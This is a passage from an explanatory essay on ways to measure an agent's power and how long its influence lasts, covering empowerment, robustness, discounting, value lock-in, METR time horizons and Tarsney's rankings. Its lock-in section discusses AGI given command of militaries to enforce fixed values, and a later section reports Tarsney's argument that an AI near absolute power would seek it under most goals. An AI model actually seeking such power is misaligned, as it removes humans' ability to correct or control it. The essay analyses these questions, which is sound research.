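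The 0.936 chance also assumes that the driver can find an open road. A driver who must commit to one road without knowing which are open has a 0.6 chance, however many independent roads there are.

The essay then notes that good highways don't help if the commuter wants to reach a cabin at the end of a gravel track. It also considers counting achievable goals, much as attainable-goal power does, but finds this flawed too, because whether a driver can get the last parking space depends on whether anyone else wants it. The essay concludes that only a whole society can have a score. To calculate that score, the essay multiplies everyone's chances of success for each combination of people's goals, assuming that each person pursues their own goal as well as they can, and then adds up the products.

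This conclusion seems too strong, because we can calculate one driver's power once we specify how the others behave. The multiplication also repeats the mistake of treating the roads as independent. If two drivers want one space and each gets it half the time, the product is 0.25, but the chance that both succeed is zero.

### Recovering from disturbances

An agent doesn't need a list of alternative routes if it can correct its course on the way. This is why Nagel and the biologist Daniel McShea take persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness. Something that reaches a place once, from one starting point, may have got there by accident or by a fixed series of movements. But if it gets there from many starting points (plasticity) and recovers when pushed aside (persistence), its destination predicts its behaviour better than any list of movements does.

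In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea describe a dung beetle moving its ball away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle keeps its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarised light in the sky, so it can correct its course after a knock, which a beetle that only repeated a stored series of steps could not do. It gets lost when researchers fit it with a shield that blocks its view upward. All its possible paths away from the pile depend on that light, just as the three roads depend on the bridge.

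By this standard, a rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, and Babcock and McShea accept that it is, to a minimal degree. They deny that it is an agent, because gravity directs it from outside and it controls no part of itself.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* turns persistence and plasticity into measurable properties. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a state in a smaller target set, even when something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify either, because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop placed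 outside doesn't return.

Yudkowsky's optimization power depends on how improbable the final state is. Flint looks instead at robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can survive and how large they can be. A ball rolling down a slope stops if someone puts a barrier in its way. If a robot lifts the ball over the barrier, the ball still reaches the bottom. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because changing a single bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

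It is easy to overestimate a basin. Flint gives a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with

x − 0.004 · x · (x² − 2).

The program still finds the answer if one overwrites its guess during the run with any number from just above 0 to about 15.8. The essay says that any number will work, but −1 leads to the negative root, −1.414, and 0 stays at 0. A guess of 100 becomes about −3,899 at the next step, and the numbers then grow without limit. The program recovers from many disturbances, but one has to test how far its basin extends.

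Robustness is a property of a whole system, which is partly why it doesn't yet measure an agent's power. The ball would usually reach the bottom without the robot, so we should credit the robot only with the extra disturbances that the system survives because of it. Flint doubts that we can always separate an agent from its surroundings in this way. A tree cut off at the base can grow a new trunk, but we can't divide the tree into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

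A robust system may be able to reach only one target. Flint therefore adds retargetability, which is how easily a tiny change can give the system a new target without making it less robust. A few changes to the robot's memory can send it to a different place, whereas the ball has only one valley floor. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells. Robustness measures how secure one goal is, while retargetability is closer to variety.

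The chance to correct failures helps Keeper B but not Keeper A. If B can look at the result and press any failed switch once more, each device ends up right with probability 0.99, and B's chance of an exact setting rises from 0.729 to 0.97. A's chance stays at 0.5 because the pump still doesn't respond to A.

### Forces toward more futures

In 2013 two researchers proposed that a physical system could behave intelligently just by moving toward states from which many different paths lead onward. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define the causal path entropy of a state x as

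S(x) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x),

written here as a sum over all paths of a given duration that start at x, with k a physical constant. S is high when many paths are about equally likely. The causal entropic force is F = T∇S, which pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest, with a strength set by T. Anyone using the formula has to choose T and the duration.

They simulated the force in four settings:

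- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it. An upright pole can easily fall to any other angle, so more paths lead onward from there.
- A large disk knocked a small disk into a narrow tube and so freed another disk inside, which the large disk could then push around.
- Two disks in separate compartments pulled together on the ends of a string and brought a third disk within reach.

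Wissner-Gross and Freer compare the last two results to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. The effects appeared only when the force was strong enough and was calculated over a long enough time horizon. For the cart, that horizon had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle.

Other scientists disputed the theory's originality and importance. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, Canessa (2013) wrote that a simpler model published a decade earlier already contained the theory's main relations. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the physics "made up", because real particles don't maximise their future paths. The science writer Philip Ball replied in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented law. But he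 thought a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company went too far by claiming that the method could reproduce complex human behaviour and earn money trading stocks.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises a more fundamental objection, arguing mathematically that the force should be zero in all four demonstrations. Suppose a walker on an endless row of squares steps left or right at random. Each step adds 1 bit of path entropy wherever the walker is, so ten steps give 10 bits from every square and the entropy doesn't rise in any direction. Kappen proves that path entropy is also the same from every starting state in any system that moves in discrete time steps and receives equally strong random pushes in every state, as the simulated systems did.

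Whether walls break the tie depends on what the description of a path includes. Kappen argues that they don't, because a particle bouncing off a wall follows a mirror image of the path it would have taken without the wall, so the bounce removes no paths. Kappen is right if the description includes the particle's velocity, which distinguishes a particle that has bounced from one that hasn't. If the description includes only which square a walker is on, a walker at the end of the row who always bounces back has only one possible next square, so entropy is lower there. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or pole results.

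Even if the force works as described, path entropy doesn't measure power, because it counts paths that nobody controls. If three coins set the devices at the empty pumping station, the entropy is 3 bits, the same as when either keeper works there and presses switches at random. Empowerment is 0 bits for the empty station, and 2 and 1.59 bits for the two keepers. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the theory to groups of animals, returns to a raw count by giving every available future path the same probability, so ten blocks of gravel again score the same as ten blocks of highway.

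A later theory separates an agent's own variety from the world's randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to take as many different paths as possible over their lifetimes. At each step the agent earns

α × (entropy of its action) + β × (entropy of the next state, given the action),

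and it adds up these amounts with a discount factor. Setting β to 0 removes any credit for coin tosses. Death leaves only one action available forever and so earns nothing more, which gives the agent a reason to survive. In a simulation with four rooms, each with food in a corner, such an agent looked for food only because it needed energy to keep moving, and it soon spread its visits over all the rooms.

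Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues contrast this with maximising empowerment, which they find tends to make agents settle into repetitive behaviour. Their principle may therefore better explain why animals play and explore, but it is a worse measure of influence because, with β at 0, it counts different actions even when they have the same effect. An agent with five buttons that do nothing, and unlimited time to press them, scores as high as one whose five buttons open doors to five equally good rooms.

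## How long an agent's influence lasts

In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' theory, an agent earns nothing more once it dies. Its earlier actions may still shape events for centuries, so an agent's lifespan is a poor guide to how long its influence lasts. Four lengths of time are easy to confuse:

- Distance of the goal: how far ahead the intended outcome lies.
- Length of the effort: how long the agent can keep working toward it.
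- Durability of the effect: how long the result survives once the agent stops.
- Durability of the ability: how long the agent remains able to act.

Suppose a woman of 85 plants an avenue of oaks so that her village will have shade a century from now. She can borrow the field for three weeks, the trees may stand for 300 years, and she will be fit enough to garden for perhaps five more. A juggler has almost the opposite profile:

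| | Planting oaks | Juggling |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the goal | 100 years | under a second |
| Length of the effort | 3 weeks | 1 hour |
| Durability of the effect | 300 years | under a second |
| Durability of the ability | 5 years | 40 years |

The future half of the time axis in Levin's cognitive light cone shows only the first row.

Ferrero (2022) points out in *Introduction to Part 7* that people can plan decades ahead but can act only where and when they are. They can achieve a distant goal by acting now and letting the effects continue, like the woman with the oaks, or by relying on themselves to do more later, like the juggler. The second way is risky over long periods because motives change, and an agent may give up the goal even if it keeps every ability it needs.

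### Discounting and the effective horizon

A discount factor γ determines how much a measure counts the future. If the present step has a weight of 1, all later steps together have a weight of γ/(1 − γ), as in the formula for POWER, and the total is 1/(1 − γ). This total is the effective horizon, the number of undiscounted steps that would have the same total weight. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Steps beyond the horizon still count, and when γ is 0.9 they have 35% of the weight. The effective horizon is also the average number of steps a process lasts if it has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. With a 10% chance of ending, for example, it lasts ten steps on average.

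The ranking of two agents can reverse as γ rises. Suppose a visiting pianist chooses one of 32 pieces on each of four evenings, which is 5 bits an evening. Every evening from now on, the hall's caretaker chooses whether to light the porch, which is 1 bit an evening. With γ at 0.9, the pianist's discounted total is 17.2 bits and the caretaker's is 10. With γ at 0.99, the pianist's is 19.7 and the caretaker's is 100. They tie when γ is about 0.946, an effective horizon of about 18 evenings.

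This kind of discounting is called exponential. Ferrero notes that philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may discount the future at all, and that those who allow it usually allow only the exponential kind. The main alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which might give a weight of 1/(1 + t) to something t days away. Suppose one official will make decisions worth 10 bits on day 10, and another will make decisions worth 15 bits on day 12. On day 0, the first official's power is 10/11 = 0.91 bits and the second's is 15/13 = 1.15 bits. On day 10, the first's is 10 bits and the second's is 15/3 = 5 bits, so their order has reversed. Exponential discounting can't cause this reversal, because the ratio of the second official's power to the first's is always 15γ²/10. Hyperbolic discounting is a poor way to measure power, because the ranking can depend on the day it is calculated.

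### How influence fades

Discounting reflects a choice by the observer, but influence also fades in the world itself. Suppose Keeper A sets the gate and the lamp and goes home, and each device then flips by itself with probability 0.1 every hour. After t hours, a device is in the position A chose with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, which allows for devices that flip away and back again. Each device contributes 1 bit of empowerment minus the uncertainty that remains about its position once we know A's choice. If Keeper B's devices flip at the same rate, the two keepers' influence fades like this:

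| Hours since the keeper left | Keeper A (bits) | Keeper B (bits) | Chance that both of A's devices are as A chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.59 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

A's bits decline faster than A's chance of success. After five hours, A has 8% of the original bits, but 44% of the time both devices are in the states A chose, compared with 25% by chance.

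B's devices fail to follow commands one time in ten at the start, so they start out as unreliable as A's devices are after an hour. B never overtakes A at these rates, though the gap between them shrinks to about 4%. If B's devices flipped with probability 0.05 an hour instead, B would lead after the first hour, with 1.25 bits to A's 1.06. Sturdier equipment can make up for less precise control, but only for someone who cares about the state of the station later.

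If A stays and resets both devices every hour, A's influence never falls below 1.06 bits. It then lasts as long as A's shift, no matter how quickly the devices drift.

### Influence at a distance

John Wentworth has proved that this loss is general, so the number of bits of optimization can only fall as an effect travels away from the agent in space or time. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box, and tilting and shaking the box leaves it equally likely to be in any of the four lowest slots. This halves the number of possible slots twice, which is 2 bits of optimization.

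The general definition compares p, the probability of each outcome with the agent, to q, its probability under a reference such as random actions. The number of bits is D = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the divergence in Garrabrant's proposal with p and q swapped.

The proof makes two assumptions. The agent's actions A affect a first thing M₁, which affects a second thing M₂, and so on, with no shortcuts. And apart from the agent, everything works the same way in both cases, so a given action has the same chances of leading to each result. We can then split the divergence for A and M₁ together in two ways:

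D(A) + D(M₁ given A) = D(M₁) + D(A given M₁).

The second term on the left is zero, because the world responds to a given action in the same way in both cases. The last term on the right can't be negative, because divergences are never negative. D(M₁) is therefore at most D(A), and the same argument applies to every later link. If Keeper A turns the gate and the lamp on, and the reference makes all settings equally likely, Keeper A has applied 2 bits at first and 1.06 bits an hour later, as in the table.

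This limits what anyone can do through a narrow channel. Suppose a video game accepts 10,000 on-off inputs a second and someone plays for an hour. If the reference is a player who presses at random, the inputs carry at most 36 million bits, so the player can't guarantee any event that had less than one chance in 2^36,000,000 under random play. But one critic pointed out that a game doesn't receive random presses when nobody is playing. If the reference is a player who never presses anything, a single press has a reference probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the limit disappears.

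The theorem also doesn't limit the size of an effect. Whether to strike a match is a 1-bit choice, but the fire can destroy a forest. A reader raised a more extreme case, in which someone sends a few lines of code to a distant computer and starts a superintelligent AI that reorganises the world. The reply was that the sender still can't choose the AI's goals without sending more bits. This is correct, but someone who could start such an AI would have power that the number of bits doesn't measure.

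Feedback changes the result because the agent can watch the chain and act on it again. The keeper who resets the devices every hour supplies new bits to replace the lost ones. Information can also make the same actions more effective. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that this gain has no upper limit. Suppose a panel sets 20 switches as instructed if the instructions begin with the right code, 0 or 1, and sets them at random otherwise. Someone who wants all 20 on and has to guess the code succeeds about half the time, which amounts to 9 bits of optimization, while someone who has seen the code always succeeds and gets 20 bits. The gain from seeing the code increases with the number of switches.

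This is consistent with Wentworth's theorem if we count the code and the instructions together. The informed person's instructions differ from random ones by 21 bits, and 20 of these reach the switches.

### Effects that maintain themselves

Under Wentworth's theorem, an effect can last indefinitely, because a link in the chain need not lose any information. An agent can also leave behind something that repairs the losses. Suppose Keeper A records each device's setting on three dials, and each dial flips with probability 0.1 an hour. At the end of every hour, a mechanism resets the device and its three dials to the setting that most of the dials show. A setting then changes only if at least two of its dials flip in the same hour, which has a probability of 0.028. Five hours after A leaves, A's influence is 0.91 bits instead of 0.16. With nine dials for each device, it is 1.92 bits.

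Institutions can preserve a choice in a similar way, by training new members to enforce old rules. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of the United States Constitution, which has helped liberal values survive in recognisable form for over 250 years. Institutions also last by destroying their rivals. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

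*What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) defines the persistence of a state of affairs as how long it lasts once it has been brought about. Irreversible changes persist without maintenance. For example, people hunted the glyptodonts, large armoured relatives of armadillos, which died out about 12,000 years ago, and the animals' absence may last until the end of the universe. The hunters' influence was durable but had little variety, since they could end a species but not create one.

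The book distinguishes the persistence of a state of affairs from its contingency, which is how much it depends on a few specific actions. Suppose that if nobody had hunted glyptodonts, a disease would have killed the last of them 50 years later. Their absence would be just as persistent, but the hunters would have made a difference for only 50 years. To measure how long influence lasts, we therefore have to estimate how long the world differs from what it would otherwise have been, as well as how long the result survives.

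### The lock-in of values

Most historical influence has faded or become impossible to trace. Some philosophers conclude that the effects of present actions will also eventually "wash out" unless humanity goes extinct. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could keep influence from fading. MacAskill builds on their work.

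Under one definition, a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay constant, so a society could become locked into an endless cycle of booms and slumps. Because the definition concerns predictability rather than control, lock-in doesn't require anyone to choose the outcome. If an asteroid destroyed all but one of several rival cultures, for example, it might lock in the survivor's values.

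MacAskill explains the argument with a hypothetical government or alliance that dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, which by then consist of machines. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single accident can destroy it. The AGIs at work may change as they learn, so the government regularly restarts the original and has it check that they still follow the goals they started with. Like the nine dials, the stored copies protect against random errors, and digital copying is far more accurate than the dials.

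The argument doesn't require a dominant power, because two rival countries could make a permanent treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems closely enough to confirm that the systems would obey it. MacAskill suggests other ways for values to last. Leaders might live indefinitely, or people might design successors who share their values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to settle them could keep them permanently.

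MacAskill thinks short periods of control could grow into permanent ones, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. The argument depends on the risk per year continuing to fall. Suppose the government has a 1% chance of losing control in each period. If the periods keep doubling, starting at 10 years, it has a 90% chance of surviving the first ten, which total 10,230 years. If every period is instead a decade, its chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 29,000.

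Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson notes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values. Software can also last forever, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson therefore argues that MacAskill's prediction of lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over the world. Hanson sees only one plausible way for this to happen in the book, which is for a single AI to quickly become far more capable than everyone else, and considers it unlikely. Even if it happened, Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

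Hanson's examples are good evidence that survival alone doesn't preserve values. They are weaker evidence against the system that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, because no city could bring back its founders and give them command of the army. But restarting the original AGI corrects only changes within the AI systems. It doesn't help if the people who control the restarts change their minds, or if the original has to apply its constitution to situations its designers never imagined.

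Some of MacAskill's mechanisms could also have the opposite effect. A commenter on his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, argued that designing new beings and modifying oneself would make society less stable. People who can rewrite their preferences can fix them permanently, but they can also change them much faster than before. The outcome depends on which they would choose, and neither MacAskill nor the commenter has evidence about that.

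Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky later listed lock-in among the weakest parts of the argument and called the original case for it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also uncertain, and expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. That would be an enormous influence by historical standards, but would leave most of the future undecided.

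### Time horizons for AI agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit METR proposed the best-known measure of AI agents in units of time, the "50% time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is how long people typically take to complete tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the agent acts, how long its effects last, or the number of steps over which its influence counts.

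In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the result is correct. To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The professionals don't know the project in advance, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new employees or freelancers.

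METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 1-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour.

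The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks of that prediction, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to test the model properly. METR had measured how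 long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with that task set.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

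The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

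METR says that a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, in human hours, and not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. In a long task, later steps depend on what happened in earlier ones, such as when tracking down a fault that reappears in a new form after each repair. The measure is therefore closest to the length of the effort, although it uses a person's working time instead of the agent's.

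The time a task takes does not indicate how long its effects will last. An agent could spend a day writing a program that the experimenters delete as soon as they have graded it, while a command that takes a person ten seconds to type can permanently erase the only copy of an archive. To measure durability, experimenters would have to stop the agent, leave its work alone for a month or a year, and then compare the result with an identical environment in which no agent had worked.

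## Ranking agents when neither can do everything the other can

A durability test would give the juggler and the woman who planted the oaks one more score each, but it would not settle which has more power, because each can do things the other can't. Almost anyone would agree, though, that one agent has more power than another if it can produce every distribution of outcomes the other can, and at least one more. Tarsney starts from this case and asks how far a ranking can extend beyond it.

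### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney describes an agent's position as a decision tree whose branches depend either on the agent's choices or on chance. Each strategy produces one probability distribution over final outcomes, and the agent can pick between strategies at random. The agent's power is the set of all distributions it can produce in these ways. A keeper who can set all three devices at the pumping station without fail can produce any distribution over the eight settings by rolling dice to choose among them.

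The simplest case is when one such set contains the other. The flawless keeper ranks above Keeper A because it can copy anything A does, tossing a coin to decide how to set the pump, and can also control the pump. Turner and colleagues' theorem about random rewards could not rank this pair.

Interiority is more demanding. The stronger agent must be able to match any distribution the weaker one can choose, and then move a little probability from any outcome to any other. The flawless keeper ranks above Keeper B in this sense, because B's mistakes leave every setting with a probability of at least 0.001, so there is always some probability to move. The flawless keeper doesn't rank above A, because when A turns the gate and the lamp on, six of the eight settings have a probability of zero, which leaves nothing to move from them.

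The other two relations are versions of these that ignore which outcomes an agent controls. Suppose a third keeper sets the pump without fail but leaves the gate and the lamp to chance. Keeper A can't do this, but if we swap the names of the pump and the gate, A can do everything the third keeper can and more.

To see whether these relations predict behaviour, Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are completely unknown and draws its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, must leave some chance for every range of utility functions, and must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Any distribution that meets these conditions is allowed. The agent then chooses between two positions, at random if they are equally good:

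| Relation | What the stronger agent can produce | What a randomly drawn agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything the weaker agent can, and more | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| Interiority | The same, with room to spare in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger position |
| Inclusion after relabelling | Everything the weaker agent can once some outcomes swap names, and more | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
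| Interiority after relabelling | The same, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |

The first result holds because the larger set contains whatever the agent would have liked best in the smaller one, and for some goals it contains something better. A gain isn't guaranteed, since someone who cares only about the gate and the lamp gains nothing by moving from A's position to the flawless keeper's. With interiority the agent always gains, because it can take the best distribution in the smaller set and shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

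One of Tarsney's examples shows that relabelling weakens the first result. One path gives prize X with probability 1/2, Y with 1/3 and Z with 1/6. Another path offers a choice between two lotteries. Both give Z with probability 1/6, but one gives X with 1/3 and Y with 1/2, while the other gives X with 1/6 and Y with 2/3. If X and Y swap names in the first path, it matches one of these lotteries, so the second path offers the same thing plus another lottery. But everyone who prefers X to Y takes the first path and everyone who prefers Y takes the second, so a randomly drawn agent is equally likely to take either.

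An agent will accept at least a small risk to move from one position to another that ranks above it by interiority. Suppose Keeper B wants one exact setting and values nothing else. B succeeds with probability 0.729, so B would accept up to a 27% chance of certain failure to become a flawless keeper.

Tarsney argues that inclusion covers some more familiar goals, such as gaining information. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it never shrinks the set of distributions available to the agent. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so the set available from one position rarely includes everything available from another.

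### Why no complete ranking predicts every choice

A complete ranking would order every pair of positions, including pairs where neither position offers all the options the other does. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof for three outcomes can be illustrated by a choice between two raffle tickets for a trip to the coast, the mountains or the city. The holder of the veto ticket can cross out one destination, and a fair coin decides between the other two. The holder of the boost ticket can name a favourite, which is drawn with probability 3/5, while each of the others has probability 1/5.

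Suppose the holder's favourite trip has a utility of 1, the least liked 0 and the other m. The veto ticket is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost ticket (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better if m is above 1/3. Tarsney calls people who would enjoy two of the three trips "easy to please", and they prefer the veto. "Hard to please" people want only one of the trips, so they prefer the boost.

A complete ranking must rank one ticket at least as high as the other. If it ranks the veto ticket at least as high, a randomly drawn agent should be at least as likely to choose the veto as the boost, whichever permitted distribution we draw from. But we can choose a distribution in which 99 agents in 100 are hard to please and the remaining probability is spread over all other utility functions, so most agents choose the boost. If the ranking instead puts the boost ticket at least as high, we can draw mostly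 easy-to-please agents, who choose the veto. Every complete ranking therefore makes a wrong prediction for some distribution. The same argument works for any larger number of outcomes.

Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure, which is the highest probability that the agent can give an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, so it is a goal in the sense used so far. The three destinations form eight events, including the empty one, which always has probability 0, and the one containing all three, which always has probability 1. The holder of the veto ticket can give each single destination a probability of 1/2 and each pair a probability of 1, for an average of 0.69. The holder of the boost ticket can give each single destination 3/5 and each pair 4/5, for an average of 0.65. The veto ticket scores higher, although hard-to-please people choose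 the boost.

Adding destinations can reverse the ranking. With eight, the veto gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/7, while the boost raises the favourite to 3/10 and leaves the rest at 1/10. The veto ticket now averages 0.57 and the boost ticket 0.60, so the predictions are now wrong for people who are easy to please.

Tarsney concludes that a notion of power worked out from first principles must either leave some pairs of agents unranked or fail to predict choices. The average over events may still describe ability reasonably well for someone who doesn't need predictions. Knowing more about the agents' goals helps predict their choices. For example, if the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, m is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so two-thirds of agents choose the veto.

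### Close to absolute power

Agents are easier to rank when one of them has absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The set of probability distributions over outcomes available to such an agent includes everyone else's, so nobody who maximises expected utility would prefer another agent's position. Absolute power is an ideal, but Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only gradually as the available distributions change.

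Suppose a careful keeper's devices each obey 99% of the time, so that an exact setting succeeds with probability 0.97. This keeper ranks above B, because the keeper can imitate B's errors by pressing the wrong switch for each device about 9% of the time. None of the four relations ranks the careful keeper above A, because the careful keeper can't reduce the probability of any setting to zero. But if utilities run from 0 to 1, A's advantage is at most 0.02 for any goal, while the careful keeper's can reach 0.49, for example when the only goal is to turn the pump on. Two agents that are both close to absolute power may also remain unranked, but the difference between them is too small to matter for most purposes.

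Tarsney applies this to AI. A future system with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power would have a reason to try for it under most goals, unless it could already expect very good results or the attempt would badly set back its goals. In a world more like the present one, even the strongest individuals are far from absolute power, and pursuing more power brings risks and can rule out a quiet private life. Power-seeking is then much harder to predict without knowing what the agent wants.

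### The keepers' scores side by side

Neither keeper at the pumping station can do everything the other can. B can give one setting a probability of 0.729, but A can't give any setting more than 0.5. A can reduce the probability of six settings to zero, but B can't reduce any setting's probability below 0.001. Swapping the names of the settings doesn't change these limits, so the keepers can't be ranked under any of the four relations.

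The comparison changes if the pump doesn't matter and we record only the gate and the lamp. A can then produce every distribution over the four remaining settings, while B's mistakes keep it away from all the extremes, so A ranks above B by interiority. The next table compares the scores in the two cases. In the first three rows and the rows for search efficiency and retries, the goal is a particular setting of the devices that matter.

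| Measure | Pump ignored: A | Pump ignored: B | Pump counted: A | Pump counted: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimization power (bits) | 2 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.19 |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.604 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance (bits) | infinite | 1.06 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| Search efficiency | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Empowerment, and goal revelation (bits) | 2 | 1.06 | 2 | 1.59 |
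| Empowerment five hours after leaving (bits) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| POWER with uniform rewards | 0.8 | at least 0.724 | 0.712 | at least 0.768 |
| Attainable-goal power, every setting a goal (bits) | 2 | 1.39 | 1 | 2.09 |
| Number of settings to aim at | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of success with one retry per device | 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Average over events | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

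If the pump doesn't matter, A leads on every measure except the number of settings, where the agents tie because that count doesn't include reliability. We should expect this agreement when one agent can do everything the other can.

The measures disagree only when the pump counts. Attainable-goal power, the chance after a retry and the first four measures depend on how often a keeper gets an exact setting, so they favour B. Counting settings favours B because B can aim at more of them. B also leads on POWER, because a wider choice raises it and mistakes lower it only a little. The average over events favours B more narrowly, because B can influence events that involve the pump but A can make many other events certain.

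Empowerment and goal revelation rank A higher because B's mistakes make it harder to infer B's choice from the result, though drift nearly removes A's lead within five hours. The cognitive light cone gives a tie in both cases if the keepers care about the same things.

Whether the two measures conflict therefore depends on B's error rate. B overtakes A at exact settings once each device obeys more than about 79% of the time, but overtakes A in empowerment only above about 94%. Between these rates, B ranks higher at exact settings and A ranks higher in empowerment.

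### When two people's powers are comparable

Political scientists had already met this problem with people instead of switches. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A full description of this power has four parts:

- Base: the resources A can draw on, such as a president's right to appoint judges.
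- Means: how A uses them, for instance by promising a judgeship.
- Scope: the responses A can obtain, such as senators letting a veto stand.
- Amount: how much A's action raises the probability of the response.

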